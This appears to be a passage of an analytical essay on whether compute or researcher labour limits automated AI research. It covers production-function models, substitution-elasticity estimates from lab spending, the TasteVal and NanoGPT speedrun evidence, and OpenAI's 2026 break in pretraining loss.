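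Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens when hardware is not fixed. More capable AI raises revenue or economic output, which pays for more chips, so experiment compute becomes part of the feedback loop instead of a limit on it. In a Cobb-Douglas form with fully automated research, the responses of progress to experiment compute and to inference compute are αλ and (1−α)λ. These add up to λ, so α drops out of this economic loop. α therefore hardly matters once a company can buy more chips, although it dominates forecasts when hardware is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues leave the loop out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly.

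In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill list experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with data, training compute and inference compute. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

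## Whether the evidence can tell the equations apart

All of these equations fit the recent history of AI software, because a forecaster can choose β to make them fit. With OpenAI's growth rates, a Cobb-Douglas form produces steady progress if

1.1·β/λ = α·1.3 + (1−α)·0.85

If λ is 1, this holds with α at 0 and β at 0.77, with α at 0.67 and β at 1.05, and with α at 1 and β at 1.18. All three versions give the same threefold improvement a year. But if the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold while compute stays the same, the first version predicts a 1,000-fold jump, the second a 10-fold jump, and the third no jump.

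If every 1% rise in staff comes with a 1.5% rise in compute, no statistical method can separate their effects on progress, and more years of the same pattern wouldn't help. Training runs also grew over the same period, so some of the progress may have come from scale instead. Economists call this an identification problem. Solving it requires a period or an experiment in which one input changes without the others.

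Software progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that estimates of it could change by close to an order of magnitude if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed.

### Four laboratories and the price of chips

Whitfill and Wu avoid having to measure progress. They look at how AI laboratories changed their mix of chips and staff as prices changed. Let w be pay per employee and p the price of a unit of compute. Under the CES form, a laboratory that keeps its costs to a minimum chooses K and L so that

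(α/(1−α))·(K/L)^(−1/σ) = p/w

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + σ·ln(α/(1−α))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is therefore the slope of a line relating compute per employee to the relative price of labour.

The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. The regressions use 27 firm-years, although those periods add up to only 25. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Pay comes from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used that year. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, so L includes only human staff.

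They then repeat the exercise with near-frontier experiments as the scarce input instead of raw compute. This adds the size of the largest training runs, T, to the equation:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + (1−σ)·ln T + constant

| Scarce input | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for poor data | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 86% |
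| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 98% |

With σ at 2.58, researchers can easily replace compute, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Even with the larger standard errors, the rough 95% intervals for the two estimates don't overlap. The interval around 2.58 runs from 1.3 to 3.9, and the one around −0.10 ends at about 0.7.

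### Why one control reverses the result

Whitfill and Wu explain that compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. To see how this produces opposite results, suppose that pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, a laboratory's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and largest training run both grow 1,000-fold.

- **Raw compute:** compute per employee rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative price. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2.
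- **Near-frontier experiments:** each experiment uses 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to pay. The number of experiments stays the same, so experiments per employee fall tenfold. Since 10 is the square root of 100, σ is 0.5.

In both cases, spending on compute has risen tenfold relative to spending on staff. If compute became cheaper, it must be a good substitute for labour, but if it became more expensive, laboratories must have trouble doing without it. The two estimates are therefore different interpretations of the same rise, and we can't tell from the spending data which is right.

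The estimates of σ in the example also depend heavily on the figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu set K at a third of training compute, OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024, for every laboratory in every year. They call this their coarsest variable. If research compute in the example had grown 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, compute per employee would have risen tenfold and experiments per employee would have fallen 100-fold. Both versions would then give a σ of exactly 1, which is the Cobb-Douglas form.

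Such a decline in research compute relative to training compute is plausible, since the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips, although it may not have happened at leading laboratories.

The assumption distorts the second regression even more. If K is always T/3, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input that might be scarce. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, once as T and once inside K. Its coefficient can therefore account for all the variation in compute, which leaves σ to measure only whether headcount moved with relative prices among years with similar training compute, and headcount hardly did. The fit is as high as 98% mainly because the regression uses training compute to predict K, which is assumed to be a third of training compute.

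Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. They consider the data for the raw-compute version relatively better, but point out that adding training compute should have made no difference if that version were correct. The reversal held in all their robustness tests, including one that left out 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research. None of those tests can supply the missing figures for K.

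Even with better figures, we couldn't distinguish between some of the places where compute could enter the equation. The discovery multiplier, like the Cobb-Douglas form, is a product of powers of K and L, so both imply a constant ratio of spending on K to spending on L. We therefore can't tell from a laboratory's budget whether researchers compete for its chips.

### Better thinking with the same chips

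Evidence from 2026 comes closer to changing one input at a time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments with a fixed supply of compute. The benchmark has eight unpublished, open-ended problems like those in frontier AI research. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, but the same separate coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so differences in programming skill do not affect the score. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

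Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half the experiment compute counts as having twice the taste. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the taste of the human standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human run.

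In the threshold equation, this result is a rise in q, the amount a laboratory learns from each experiment. It counts against any version in which automated researchers can only run the experiments people would have chosen. It doesn't distinguish the threshold equation from the Cobb-Douglas form, where it can be explained by an increase in effective labour. To make up for having 2.3 times less compute, Opus 5.5 would have to supply 5.4 times the expert's effective labour if α is 0.67, but only 1.7 times as much if α is 0.4.

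A CES ceiling also limits the amount of compute that better thinking can save. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, even unlimited labour could save no more than a factor of 5.7. A factor of 2.3 is compatible with that ρ, but not with one below about −0.83. The factor has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the recent pace continued, it would pass 5.7 in about four months and 32, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2, in just under a year. Later results could therefore rule out some of the ceilings forecasters have proposed, at least for small experiments.

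The scores at the end of each run have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. Both trends are possible if scores rise slowly with compute. For example, if doubling the compute raises a score by 5%, a model that scores 6% higher counts as 2.3 times as efficient. Recent models may therefore be reaching earlier models' scores sooner without scoring much higher by the end, a pattern that a ceiling would also produce.

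The budget for a TasteVal run is about a millionth of the compute in a 2025 frontier training run. TasteVal therefore can't show whether good judgement at that scale also works for large models, or whether the smallest informative experiment needs more compute as frontier training runs grow.

### The price of a 1% improvement

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. Progress in the contest can't come from larger training runs, because the hardware and the target stay the same. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the contest's falling training times to complement experiments on how the value of algorithms changes with scale.

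Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated in July 2026 that this progress took roughly 1,650 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each of the 82 records. Since early 2025, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

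That price stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, a constant price for each proportional gain means that β is close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The record covers only one doubling of efficiency, and it leaves out most of the work behind ideas that contestants took from published research.

The two contributors were responsible for 25 records, and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute. They estimated an average of 24 hours of work per record for the six records METR asked about. If the other records took as long, the contributors' time was worth about $90,000 and compute was about 7% of the total cost. The method that gives an α of 0.67 for OpenAI would give 0.07 here. One contributor told METR that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute.

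This suggests that α depends on the size of the models under study and isn't a fixed property of AI research. A laboratory with too few chips for its researchers could move the extra researchers to problems like this one. How much that would achieve depends on whether their discoveries carry over to large models. At least one discovery did carry over. Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

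METR then gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve a recent record. It calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. The best results were $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which sped up training by about 1.5%, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which sped it up by about 1%. These horizons depend heavily on how much it costs people to make the same progress. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizons fall to $120 and $160, respectively. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

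Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, compared with 7% for the two people. METR attributes the high share to an inefficient set-up, in which each agent had continuous access to 32 chips and no strong reason to save them. A rise in compute's share of spending when labour becomes cheap would suggest that σ is below 1 and that compute is a bottleneck, but here the set-up may explain the rise. Repeating the runs with several limits on chips would show how much compute the agents needed.

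### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its models' loss, or how well they predict text, before any later training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a common measure for safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment that actually came next.

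On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. The geometric average probability given to the correct continuation rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 published models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger proportional increase in compute.

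Automated researchers became much more useful over the same period and may have caused the break. If they did, labour must have a large effect on progress, which would be evidence against the equations with a low ceiling. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous commenter gw, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied ideas that people had already found, and then used its accumulated chips for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

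The early data fit this account well. The first line falls by only about 0.07, no more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The factor of seven therefore comes from comparing a rapid recovery with a long pause. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.045 a year on average, only twice the earlier rate.

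The payoff multiplier predicts a pause followed by a sudden gain if researchers keep finding ideas while training runs stay the same size. The ideas accumulate, and larger runs then make them more valuable all at once. The harsher version in Cunningham and colleagues, M = min(B, C), predicts an even sharper break. But OpenAI's chart can't confirm either prediction, because it plots loss against release date instead of training compute, which Raschka would have preferred. A company can also use better algorithms to make a model cheaper instead of better, in which case its loss stays flat while A rises. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 and the earlier GPT-4.5 have similar losses. If GPT-5.5 took much less compute to train, that is substantial software progress that the chart doesn't show.

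The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments after GPT-4, which can change the average loss per fragment, and its test sample is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz considers unlikely but possible.

Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve but points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

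The indices also have breaks, at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, separates the trend by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, which happened when agents were still poor. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale training of reasoning models later.

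The 2026 break in loss does not appear in two capability indices. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use long outputs, so a model that predicts the next token better doesn't necessarily gain as much from extended reasoning.

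All this evidence concerns the results of research. To test where compute belongs in the equation, an outsider would also need to know how many chips and researchers, human or automated, produced each improvement. Companies have some of this information. METR examined internal evidence from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to interpret the internal evidence, because much of it had several plausible explanations.

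### Experiments that move one input at a time

Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random. If some teams get a tenth of the usual compute and others ten times as much, differences in their average progress must come from compute. A laboratory could instead hold experiment compute fixed and increase the number of AI agents. It would need separate chips to run the agents, because otherwise adding agents would leave less compute for experiments.

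The equations make different predictions for these two tests. The table gives progress relative to a normal team, with λ set to 1. For the payoff multiplier, progress means the value of new ideas in a training run of fixed size. The threshold predictions assume that a normal team is just large enough to run every experiment its chips allow, and that extra researchers don't choose better experiments.

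| Where compute enters | A tenth of the compute | 10 times the compute | 10 times the agents | 1,000 times the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, or payoff multiplier | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Discovery multiplier | 0.87 | 1.15 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 63 |
| Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.67 | 0.21 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 10 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4, equal weights | 0.24 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
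| Threshold | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tests that make only small changes, or change inputs in only one direction, would miss some of the differences between the equations. The last Cobb-Douglas row and the CES row give almost the same result when compute falls to a tenth or the number of agents rises tenfold. They differ by a factor of two when compute rises tenfold or the number of agents rises 1,000-fold. Only CES and the threshold predict that cutting compute hurts more than raising it helps.

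Duplicated work could make the results ambiguous. If ten times the agents make progress 3.2 times as fast, α could be 0.5 with no duplication, or λ could be 0.5 with compute having no effect. A third group of teams, with both ten times the agents and ten times the compute, would separate these cases. Their progress should rise by a factor of 10^λ in every row except the discovery multiplier, where it would rise slightly more. That increase gives λ, and the other groups' results then give α and ρ.

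Randomising compute budgets within one company looks feasible. Suppose half the projects get a third of the usual compute and the other half get three times the usual. If the progress of otherwise similar projects typically varies by a factor of about 4.5, roughly 100 projects in each group would be enough to distinguish an α of 0.4 from one of 0.67.

But a team with few chips could borrow results from a team with many, which would make the test understate the value of compute. A short test could overstate it, because researchers need time to find methods that suit a smaller budget. A short test would also show only the immediate effect of each input. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on β, and estimating β requires following the teams until their easy ideas run out.

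A third kind of test would retry discoveries from small experiments at a series of larger scales. The Cobb-Douglas and CES forms contain no effect of scale on an idea's value, so they predict roughly the same compute-equivalent gain in large runs as in small ones. With s set to 0.39, the value Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, the payoff multiplier predicts that an idea's gain grows about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute. The threshold predicts that the ideas that do best in models below some size will do little better than a random selection of ideas when tried in large models.

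To test that prediction, researchers would have to retry ideas in larger models whether they failed or succeeded in small ones. If they retried only the successes, they would learn how often ideas that worked in small models fail in larger ones, but not how many good ideas had failed in the small ones. They would miss ideas like RoPE, which did nothing in very small models but worked well in somewhat larger ones.

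Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how fast the smallest reliable experiment grows relative to the frontier, which would give an estimate of δ, the exponent that links the two. The last steps of the series would be very expensive because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, testing an idea at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that much.
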